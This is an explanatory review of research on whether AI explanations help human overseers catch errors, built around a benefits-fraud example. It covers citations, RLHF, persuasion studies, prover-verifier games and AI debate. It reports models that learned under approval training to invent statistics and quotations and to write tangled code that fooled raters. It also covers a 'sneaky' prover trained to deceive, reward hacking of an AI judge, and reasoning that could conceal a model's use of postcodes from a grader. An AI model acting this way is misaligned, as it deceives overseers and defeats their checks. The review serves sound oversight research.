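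### Glancing at the reason

An explanation cannot help someone who doesn't read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) had assumed that their participants would read the explanations. They analysed the decisions of 283 people on Prolific who predicted which students would drop out of university. Participants made a first choice from a table of facts about each student, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Some saw no explanation, while others saw how important each fact had been to the suggestion, shown by colours in the table, a bar chart or a written paragraph.

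To find out who was paying attention, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling people to choose the wrong answer. Of the people who passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it. The researchers thought afterwards that they had hidden it too well. The people who missed it did about as well on the task as people in a supervised laboratory session, so they were not just clicking at random. But the AI had agreed with everybody's first choice on that case, and across the experiment people spent only about half as long on their second decision when the AI agreed with them. The officer is probably also least likely to notice a bad reason when she already finds the claim suspicious.

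When participants disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong, so they could tell the difference to some extent. Written explanations were the most convincing. They multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5 compared with no explanation, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 22. But they hardly helped people with no experience of AI tell right answers from wrong ones. These people switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong.

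Part of this effect may come from a change in the AI system. The researchers tested the paragraphs and bar charts in a second round, after replacing the first round's simulated AI with a real model. The two systems were equally accurate but may have made different mistakes, and some mistakes are harder to catch.

Making people choose first may itself reduce overreliance. In a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, this and similar ways of making people think for themselves reduced overreliance more than explanations did, although participants liked them less. Choosing first may also have a drawback, because people in the dropout experiment who spent longer on their first choice were less willing to change it. An officer who had to judge each claim before seeing the flag would probably reject more of the model's errors, but might also fail to correct more of her own.

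Eye tracking measures attention more directly. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, studied 16 hospital staff using a prototype that suggests changes to a ward's shift plan. Twelve drew up such plans as part of their jobs, and the other four were nurses. They accepted or declined twelve suggestions, six of which came with a short explanation, such as "reduction of overstaffing".

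With explanations, the staff spent a median of 24% of their viewing time on the suggestions and 64% on the shift plan, compared with 19% and 71% without. They accepted about as many suggestions, an average of 4.50 out of six compared with 4.44, and were no more confident in their decisions. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the explanations reduced the need to check the plan by eye. That could be more efficient, but the plan is also where a manager would notice that a suggestion gives one nurse every weekend shift. We can't tell from the number of suggestions the staff accepted whether they checked them less well.

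Explanations can also make people more critical. In an experiment by Spillner and colleagues, 80 people guessed whether old Eurovision Song Contest entries had finished first or last, then saw the guesses of a simulated AI that was right half the time. Half of them also read explanations that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. Fewer of these people followed the AI's suggestions, and they were more critical of its performance, yet they reported trusting it more.

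The participants who received explanations were already doing better before they saw any, and only 31 participants answered the trust questionnaire, so the result is weak evidence about the explanations. Participants had also heard a clip of each song, while the AI supposedly had only the lyrics and a few details about the entry, so they could check a silly reason against information of their own, which the officer often lacks.

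### When checking gets cheaper

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations often fail because people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If a task is easy, people can check the AI's answer without an explanation, so an explanation saves them little effort. If the explanation is as hard to follow as the task is to do, they may reasonably ignore it.

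In experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, when the task was harder, people used the AI's explanations and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only its predictions. Overreliance rose when the explanations were harder to understand and fell when people were offered a bonus for doing the task properly. People would also give up some of their pay for an AI that gave more understandable explanations. The researchers conclude that overreliance is partly a strategic choice, which means that an office could change it by changing how much effort checking takes.

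For example, the officer could check the reason "declared rent is £900, but the tenancy agreement on page 3 lists £650" in half a minute. If her screen showed only "housing costs inconsistent", she would have to search the whole file, and she might not do that on a busy day.

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify that the AI's answer is correct. They argue that describing how the AI reached the answer is not enough. They also think most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation, so explanations will usually fail to make a person and an AI together more accurate than either alone.

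A person's reliance on a model can be judged by its outcome or by her strategy. An officer who accepts a wrong flag has relied on the model too much, judged by the outcome. But if she couldn't check the flag, and the model is right about such claims more often than she is, accepting it may still have been the best strategy. Telling her to be more careful would then achieve little, and her department would need a better model or a second source of information.

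*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) provides the best recent evidence that explanations can help. Participants answered questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only its answers got 48.5% right, while those who also saw explanations by a language model got 72.5%. The group with explanations agreed more often with the AI's correct answers and recovered more often from its wrong ones. It was the only group to outperform the AI, which participants could not have done by always agreeing with it.

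This fits Fok and Weld's argument, because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of an explanation with the passage and notice where it goes wrong. But ease of verification can't fully account for the result, because explanations by human experts were presumably just as easy to compare with the passage, and people who saw those got only 55.5% right.

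Marusich and colleagues describe another experiment on LSAT questions, a 2025 study by Bo and colleagues, in which a language model's help made people more accurate but still slightly less accurate than the model alone. Marusich and colleagues also mention an experiment by Leichtmann and colleagues in which explanations improved people's decisions about picking mushrooms. A mushroom picker can look at the gills and the stem, so she can check an explanation that mentions them.

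Fact-checking seems suited to verification, since a person can read the sources. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations from language models with search results in experiments with 80 crowdworkers. People relied too heavily on the models when the explanations were wrong. Si and colleagues warned that such explanations may not reliably replace reading the passages found by search.

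In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people recruited on Prolific reviewed eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, they saw an AI's verdict, how certain it was, and two documents they could click to open, then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. The AI was wrong about half the claims. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, a second saw an explanation of what made the AI more or less certain, and a third saw the verdict and certainty restated in a sentence instead of an explanation.

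| | No explanation | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| Opened all the documents | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The differences in how often people used the verdict were not statistically significant. All three groups could tell right verdicts from wrong ones about equally well, with a gap of 37 to 39 percentage points between the first two rows. But people who had an explanation were much less likely to read everything.

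Participants said they had used the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than anything else on the screen. Some used the explanations to check the AI's work against the documents, and one wrote that "by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic". People who trusted the system more tended to rely less on the documents. Every group could open the documents, so the experiment can't show how much worse people would have done without them. The results suggest that explanations need not increase overreliance when people can easily open the evidence.

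People use evidence less when it takes more effort to reach. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people relied less on an AI's wrong answers when it listed its sources, although they clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. They suspect that the sources' reputation influenced people more than their content did. *Is That Clear?* (2026) also reports that both explanations and sources can make people less willing to ask a follow-up question.

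### Evidence that only seems to settle the matter

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model that cited sources. They were better equipped to check an AI's answers than almost anyone else in these experiments. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model's help. They also judged whether each source supported the model's answer.

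Physicians were worse at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones when they thought a source supported the model. When they had been wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if they saw no supporting source and 77% if they saw one, a difference of 43 percentage points. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they gave up their own answer 8% of the time without a source and 65% with one, a difference of 57 points.

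The sources may not have caused all of this. Physicians judged for themselves whether a source supported an answer, and those who already found the answer convincing might have read its source more generously. Even so, the result casts doubt on the hope that citations will protect people from overreliance, because many physicians gave up a correct answer for a wrong one despite their medical training and having the sources in front of them.

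Fok and Weld's argument still holds if one applies it strictly, because a source can support a statement without settling the question. For example, a paper may confirm that a disease causes fever and fatigue without showing that this patient has it. The physician has then verified one step of the argument but not the diagnosis. Similarly, the officer confirmed that a claimant's rent was high relative to his income, but that is true of many honest people. A reason she can partly check may even be more dangerous than one she can't check at all, since finding the stated fact in the file makes the flag seem confirmed.

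On the LSAT, checking the steps of an argument does much to check the answer. Checking most of the reasons on the officer's screen tells her much less. She can confirm from the file that the bank details changed twice, but only an investigation can establish whether the claimant committed fraud. The reason about the tenancy agreement is a partial exception, because a false declaration of rent is close to what she has to decide. If Fok and Weld are right, her department should expect reasons to help with flags like that one and to help little with the rest.

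An AI system could also show an overseer how often it was correct when it flagged similar cases. Spillner and colleagues describe an experiment by Lai and colleagues in which people who saw the AI's prediction with a statement of its accuracy made the best decisions, better than those who saw the prediction with an explanation. We would expect this if overseers need good grounds for trust. But the statement still seemed to raise trust when the stated accuracy was only 50%, so people may not have been using it as evidence.

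### Experts, novices and paid participants

Knowing the subject helps people find errors, as it did for the participants who judged familiar handwritten digits, but it doesn't protect them completely. Across all the questions that physicians had right and the language model had wrong, the physicians gave up their correct answers about a third of the time.

Knowing about AI seems to make people more sceptical of its suggestions, whether right or wrong. In the dropout experiment by Spillner and colleagues, wrong suggestions misled participants with experience of AI 32% of the time and those without it 40% of the time. But the experienced participants accepted fewer of the suggestions that would have corrected their mistakes, 47% compared with 51%. They told right suggestions from wrong ones slightly better, but they were misled less often partly because they changed their minds less often overall.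 Their advantage looked larger with written explanations, when they switched 51% of the time if the AI was right and 37% if it was wrong. Those figures come from small groups, and with bar charts wrong suggestions persuaded the experienced participants more often than correct ones did.

The physicians and hospital staff were the participants most like real overseers in these experiments. They had professional knowledge of the decisions involved, although they too were taking part in a study and no patient depended on the outcome. The experiments on news labels, dropouts, incomes and fact-checking used paid online participants, most of whom had no special knowledge of the subject and little to lose from a wrong answer.

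It is hard to say which way this biases the results. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people rely less on an AI's wrong answers when there is a larger reward for answering correctly, so an officer who cares about claimants might check more carefully than someone earning a few pounds on Prolific. But an officer may also have to justify each disagreement with the AI to a supervisor and make the same kind of decision all day for years, which might lead them to check less carefully than the Prolific participants, who did neither.

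Participants may also learn more about when the AI is wrong than the officer can. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers told people the right answers, and within a few rounds people adjusted their reliance on a language model to its accuracy. The paper notes that such prompt feedback may be rare in practice, and least likely where overreliance is most worrying. The officer rarely learns how a case turned out, and so would have little chance to adjust.

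## What happens when explanations are trained or chosen to win approval

A benefits office could have a language model write several reasons for each flag, ask officers to rate them, and keep the kind that officers rate highest. Developers do much the same on a larger scale when they train language models on people's ratings. Raters respond both to how informative an explanation is and to how convincing it sounds, and they can't easily separate the two. Choosing explanations by approval can therefore make them more informative, but it may add far more persuasion than information, and under some conditions it removes information. An opposing explanation sometimes counteracts this, most clearly when the two sides can quote evidence.

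### How ratings train a language model

The usual method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF:

1. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score.
3. They adjust the language model so that it writes answers the reward model scores highly.

In a common version of step 2, if *r*(*y*) is the score of answer *y*, the probability that a rater prefers *y* to another answer *y*′ is

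1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y*′))))

Answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer with a one-point lead wins about 73% of the time.

Training explanations to win approval can make them misleading even if nobody intends to mislead. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between an answer being correct, a human rater approving it, and the reward model scoring it highly. Training optimizes only the reward model's score. If hurried raters approve answers that are assertive or long, the reward model learns to score such answers highly, and the language model learns to write them.

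### Choosing the best of sixteen

A small model shows how much persuasion a choice like this can add. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose each reason a language model might write for a flag has some informativeness *I* and some persuasiveness *P*, and that officers' ratings add the two:

*R* = *I* + *P*

Both vary from reason to reason along a bell curve, *I* with a standard deviation of 1 and *P* with a standard deviation of 2, and they are uncorrelated. The ratings then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²) = √5, or about 2.24. The highest of 16 random draws from a bell curve lies on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-rated of 16 reasons has a rating almost 4 points above average. *I* and *P* contribute to this in proportion to their variances, which are 1 and 4:

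- Gain in *I* = 1.77 × 1/√5 ≈ 0.8
- Gain in *P* = 1.77 × 4/√5 ≈ 3.2

The office gets a more informative reason than it would by picking one at random. But the rating has risen five times as much as the informativeness, so a manager who relied on ratings would greatly overestimate the progress. If officers could have rated informativeness alone, choosing in the same way would have raised *I* by about 1.8.

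Now suppose the more informative reasons tend to be less persuasive. This could easily happen with the fraud model, because "two changes of bank details count only if the claimant has recently moved" is harder to understand than "an attempt to conceal income". If the correlation between *I* and *P* is ρ, the gain in *I* is proportional to 1 + 2ρ, which is negative when ρ is below −0.5. At ρ = −0.7, choosing the best-rated of 16 reasons lowers *I* by about 0.5 but raises *P* by about 3.1.

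The threshold depends on how strongly persuasiveness affects the ratings. If *P* varied no more than *I* did, the choice could not reduce *I*, however negatively the two were correlated. An office that trained its raters to discount fluent wording would therefore gain some protection, even if such wording still swayed them occasionally.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this rule. They study sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, but the rule covers any trait *g* that an answer can have. If *U* is the share of possible answers that score no higher than a given answer, then choosing the best of *N* answers changes the average of *g* by

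*N* × Cov(*g*, *U*^(*N*−1))

The trait becomes more common if it goes with high scores and less common if it goes with low ones. As *N* grows, the formula gives more weight to the highest scores. Shapira and colleagues show that in training, rare answers with extreme scores can reverse the effect, so a trait that becomes less common under mild training may become more common under stronger training. They also show that training cannot amplify a trait that doesn't vary between the model's answers. For example, if a model almost never agrees with a false statement, there are hardly any answers that do so for the reward model to score highly.

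In Chen and colleagues' test, the explanations that people found more plausible were hardly any better for predicting a model's answers. Choosing real explanations by approval may therefore make almost no difference to how informative they are.

### Raters before and after training

Wen and colleagues tested whether training on approval makes language models more convincing without making them more accurate. They used two models that were small even by 2024 standards. One answered two-choice questions about long stories and argued for its answers. The other wrote short programs.

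The researchers trained two versions of the first model, each with a different reward model. One reward model was based on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers. They had too few human ratings for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because they had found that human raters mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

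They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge outputs from before and after training, using 250 questions for each task. The readers could see the story and had three minutes per question. The programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
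|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. In the first row, raters ended up wrong more than half the time. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so the raters hadn't become lazier.

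The trained model invented statistics and quotations that raters found convincing, whereas the untrained model's inventions were sometimes irrelevant to its answer. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were also no longer self-contradictory. In programming, it wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so raters had to rely on their own tests, which its wrong programs often passed.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem that training on approval produces persuasion. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll checked the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious problems with the training. The code cut the stories so short that in about 86% to 88% of cases the model didn't have enough of the story to work out the answer. The reward model wasn't given any of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right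 but couldn't check whether it was right.

Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general preferences, using a newer language model and giving both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer sacrificed accuracy for a higher score. When they shortened the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly improved but didn't fall. They didn't repeat the human ratings, the other story experiment or the programming experiment. One of the original researchers told them that the team had deliberately withheld part of the story from the reward model, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen all of it either. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead.

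The experiment is therefore poor evidence about how much ordinary training misleads people, but it suggests when to expect the problem. The model learned to be persuasive when neither it nor its grader had the evidence needed to settle the question. Language models are rarely trained on stories this way, but a model that writes reasons for fraud flags easily could be. If officers rate the reasons without knowing what investigators found, they can only reward the ones that sound right.

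### How persuasive AI systems have become

The more persuasive AI systems can be, the more a rating can reward persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several language models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI without being told which, then rated their agreement again.

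Most of the human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the proposals and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

| Human persuaders | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 8.2 points |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 4.6 points |
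| 19 professional canvassers | 5.9 points |

In the fourth experiment, people chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to an AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, while talking to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised them by 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. It replied almost at once with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was no longer more persuasive than debaters who had since practised against it. Under these limits, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, persuaders who made more claims changed people's minds more.

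Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated as accurate ones with persuasion and with people's feeling that they had learned a lot. The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the feeling that the other side had lied or made things up. So people could leave the conversations feeling that they had learned something, whether or not they had.

This also complicates the view that explanation works mainly by authority, because people who didn't know whether they were talking to an expert, a stranger or a machine could not have been deferring to official standing. They may have taken the large number of facts as a sign of competence, but Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell whether they did, or whether more facts just gave people more chances to find an argument that appealed to them.

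When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading may not help an overseer much, because the benefits officer decides on a flag within minutes of reading the reason for it, and the next flag comes with a new reason.

These experiments concerned political opinions and a small donation, and the researchers instructed the AI to persuade. An AI explaining its own output has no such instruction, but training it to win approval might unintentionally give it a similar aim.

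### Solutions that a weaker checker can verify

One remedy is to reward explanations for being easy to check. Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this with grade-school maths problems. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. A larger model, the prover, writes solutions and earns a reward when the verifier accepts a correct one (in its helpful role) or a wrong one (in its sneaky role). The verifier then trains on the new solutions, including the ones that fooled it, and the process repeats.

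As training progressed, people with limited time got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though only a small AI had checked the solutions during training. But they got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the same procedure also produced a better deceiver. Developers would have to be sure which prover they were releasing.

Making solutions easy to check also lowered accuracy. A model trained only to be correct solved more problems, but its solutions were harder to follow. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) calls this loss of accuracy the legibility tax and proposes to avoid it by having one model solve the problem and another translate the solution into a form that the weaker checker can verify. The paper reports that this worked without lowering accuracy.

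A translated solution can help someone check an answer without showing how the first model reached it. That hardly matters for a maths problem, but it matters for a fraud flag, because a checkable argument about the claimant's rent could help the officer decide the case and still hide the model's reliance on postcodes.

The method also needs answers that are known to be right or wrong. Kirchner and colleagues hope that later work will need few or none. A benefits office has such answers only for the claims that investigators have followed up.

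### Two advisers instead of one

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a remedy called debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides between them. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie.

The illustration with 16 reasons shows why this might work. An adviser that always gives the most convincing of 16 arguments gains about 3.2 points of persuasiveness, whether it argues for the right answer or the wrong one. If an equally skilled opponent does the same, the two gains cancel on average, and the remaining difference in persuasiveness depends more on the information in their arguments. But the gains won't cancel if the wrong answer is easier to make convincing.

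Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a judge talks to a single adviser who may be arguing for the wrong answer. Julian Michael and colleagues tested both in 2023, with people as the advisers. Judges answered questions about a story, of which they could read only the passages the advisers quoted. They were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after hearing one adviser. Debate had no such advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human advisers.

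A year later, Akbir Khan and colleagues got better results with AI debaters on the same kind of question. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive, partly by having them choose the most convincing of several arguments, and this made judges more accurate. This kind of selection favours persuasion in a single adviser, but it seems to have favoured the truth when debaters faced an opponent.

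In both experiments, the debaters could settle the question by quoting the story, and the judge could see that a quotation was genuine. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, summarise later research in which the debaters had no such text. In those studies, debate didn't consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly, and in one it helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a comparison of four oversight methods in which debate did best for a given gap in ability, but all four became less reliable as the supervised system grew stronger.

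In the benefits office, one model could argue for a flag and another against it. The second might point out that the claimant had just moved to a refuge, and the officer could check this in the file. Debate helps less when the file contains nothing relevant to the question.

The officer also couldn't use clarity to tell which side was more sincere. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models persuaded judges more often when they argued for what they had said they believed before the debate. Yet when judges compared the quality of the arguments, they preferred those that went against the model's stated belief, especially on clarity. When the two sides took turns, judges also favoured the one that spoke second.

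### Judges who already have an opinion

Overseers usually start with a view. An officer who has seen several fraudulent claims from one estate will have those cases in mind when reading both sides of a debate about the next claim from there. *Confirmation bias* (2025) argues that evaluators' prior beliefs can distort oversight methods such as debate, and that people are more likely to defer inappropriately when they think the system knows more than they do.

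*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19. After a debate, they correctly judged 70.1% of factual claims about the disease. AI judges role-playing people with similar backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

Carro and colleagues chose subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic airliners and mirror life, which is hypothetical life built from mirror-image molecules. They recruited people so that about half held a false general belief about the subject, for instance that supersonic aircraft never existed. Each person chose between two specific statements, then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three short turns per side, or questioned a single adviser, and then chose again.

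Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a statistically significant increase, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after advice from a single adviser. But the debate group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. Judging by the percentages, the debate group had only about 90 people and the other about 80, so chance could explain both the nine-point gap between their final scores and the debate group's lead over guessing.

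Combining several judges' votes helped more. When votes were weighted by each judge's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further. Confidence was also a better guide to accuracy than in many of the experiments on felt understanding. Among people who had read a debate, 61% of all judgements were right, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. An office could therefore send cases on which officers remain unsure to an investigator.

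AI judges gave mixed results. When the researchers gave them no prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance. In panels of identical AI judges, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a correct answer than a wrong one, but this reversed when the panel contained different models.

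### Picking the right side and understanding why

A judge who picks the right side of a debate may have followed the argument, or may have noticed only that the other side left an objection unanswered. Goldman thinks this can give a novice a good reason to believe the side that raised the objection. The judge would then have a reason to trust that side without understanding much of the argument, and might not be able to judge the next case if it raised a different objection.

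Carro and colleagues ran a test that could help tell these apart, which they say earlier debate experiments had not tried. Some judges read a debate about one question and then answered a different question on the same subject. For example, they might read a debate about whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only concerned exploratory research. They then had to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Judges could work out the answer if they had learned from the debate that such aircraft carried passengers, but not if they remembered only which side had won.

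These judges were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered before the debate. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, because judges who answered the debated question scored almost the same, 57.6%. But 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing, and plausible values ran from 49% to 67%. The judges may have learned something general about the subject, or nothing they could use elsewhere.

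Even a clear success would show only that judges had learned about aircraft. If an officer read arguments for and against a hundred flags, her office would still need a simulation test to find out whether she had learned anything about the fraud model.

### Training with an opponent

Debate can also be used in training, so that a model learns to write answers that survive criticism. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tried this at Google DeepMind with difficult maths problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They replaced human raters with a weaker AI judge that did not change during training. In the ordinary version, a model wrote a solution and earned a reward based on how often the judge accepted it. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that saw the solution and argued against it. If the solution earned a reward of *r*, the critic earned 1 −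 *r*.

In the ordinary version, without a critic, rewards kept rising while the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones and the model's accuracy began to fall. With a critic, the judge stayed about as reliable as at the start. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. It also stayed near its peak, which is more important because a developer without correct answers to compare with could not tell when to stop the ordinary version before it got worse.

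Training with a critic was also slower, because the researchers had to make each adjustment smaller and spend half the training on the critic. This may explain some of the delay in exploiting the judge.

The critic could mislead the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won nearly every time, whether or not the solution was wrong, because the judge favoured length. The researchers stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words. Hackenburg and colleagues removed the AI's advantage over debaters by limiting how much and how fast it could write. A department could set such a limit on the reasons its officers read, although Kenton and colleagues point out that a short critique may leave out detail that would have helped the judge.

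Their judge had to decide only whether the final answer was correct, so a solution with a correct answer deserved to win even if its reasoning was faulty. The training therefore shows that an opponent can keep a grader from overrelying on explanations by accepting wrong answers, but not that the explanations got better. No people took part, so it is uncertain whether a human judge would have benefited as much.

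### Hiding the reasoning from the grader

The model in this experiment wrote out its reasoning before each answer, and the judge saw only the answer. OpenAI similarly keeps automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning during reinforcement learning, according to its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026).

If a grader read the model's reasoning and marked down anything suspicious, the reasoning would become one more explanation that the model learns to write for approval. If the grader penalised every mention of postcodes, for example, the model could avoid the penalty by no longer using postcodes, or by using them without mentioning them. The grader would see the same improvement in either case, and people who later read the reasoning would have lost their best chance of noticing that the model still used postcodes.

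Hiding the reasoning removes that direct pressure, but it doesn't make the reasoning faithful. The same model writes the reasoning and the answer, so habits it learns from graded answers may spread to the reasoning. Its reasoning may also omit something that influenced the answer, even if nobody rewarded the model for omitting it.

The practice also does little to keep the reason on the officer's screen accurate, because graders do see that part of the output. An auditor with access to the ungraded reasoning could compare it with the displayed reason. If the reasoning repeatedly referred to the claimant's address but the displayed reason mentioned only her rent, the auditor would have grounds to warn the office, whatever rating the officers had given that reason.
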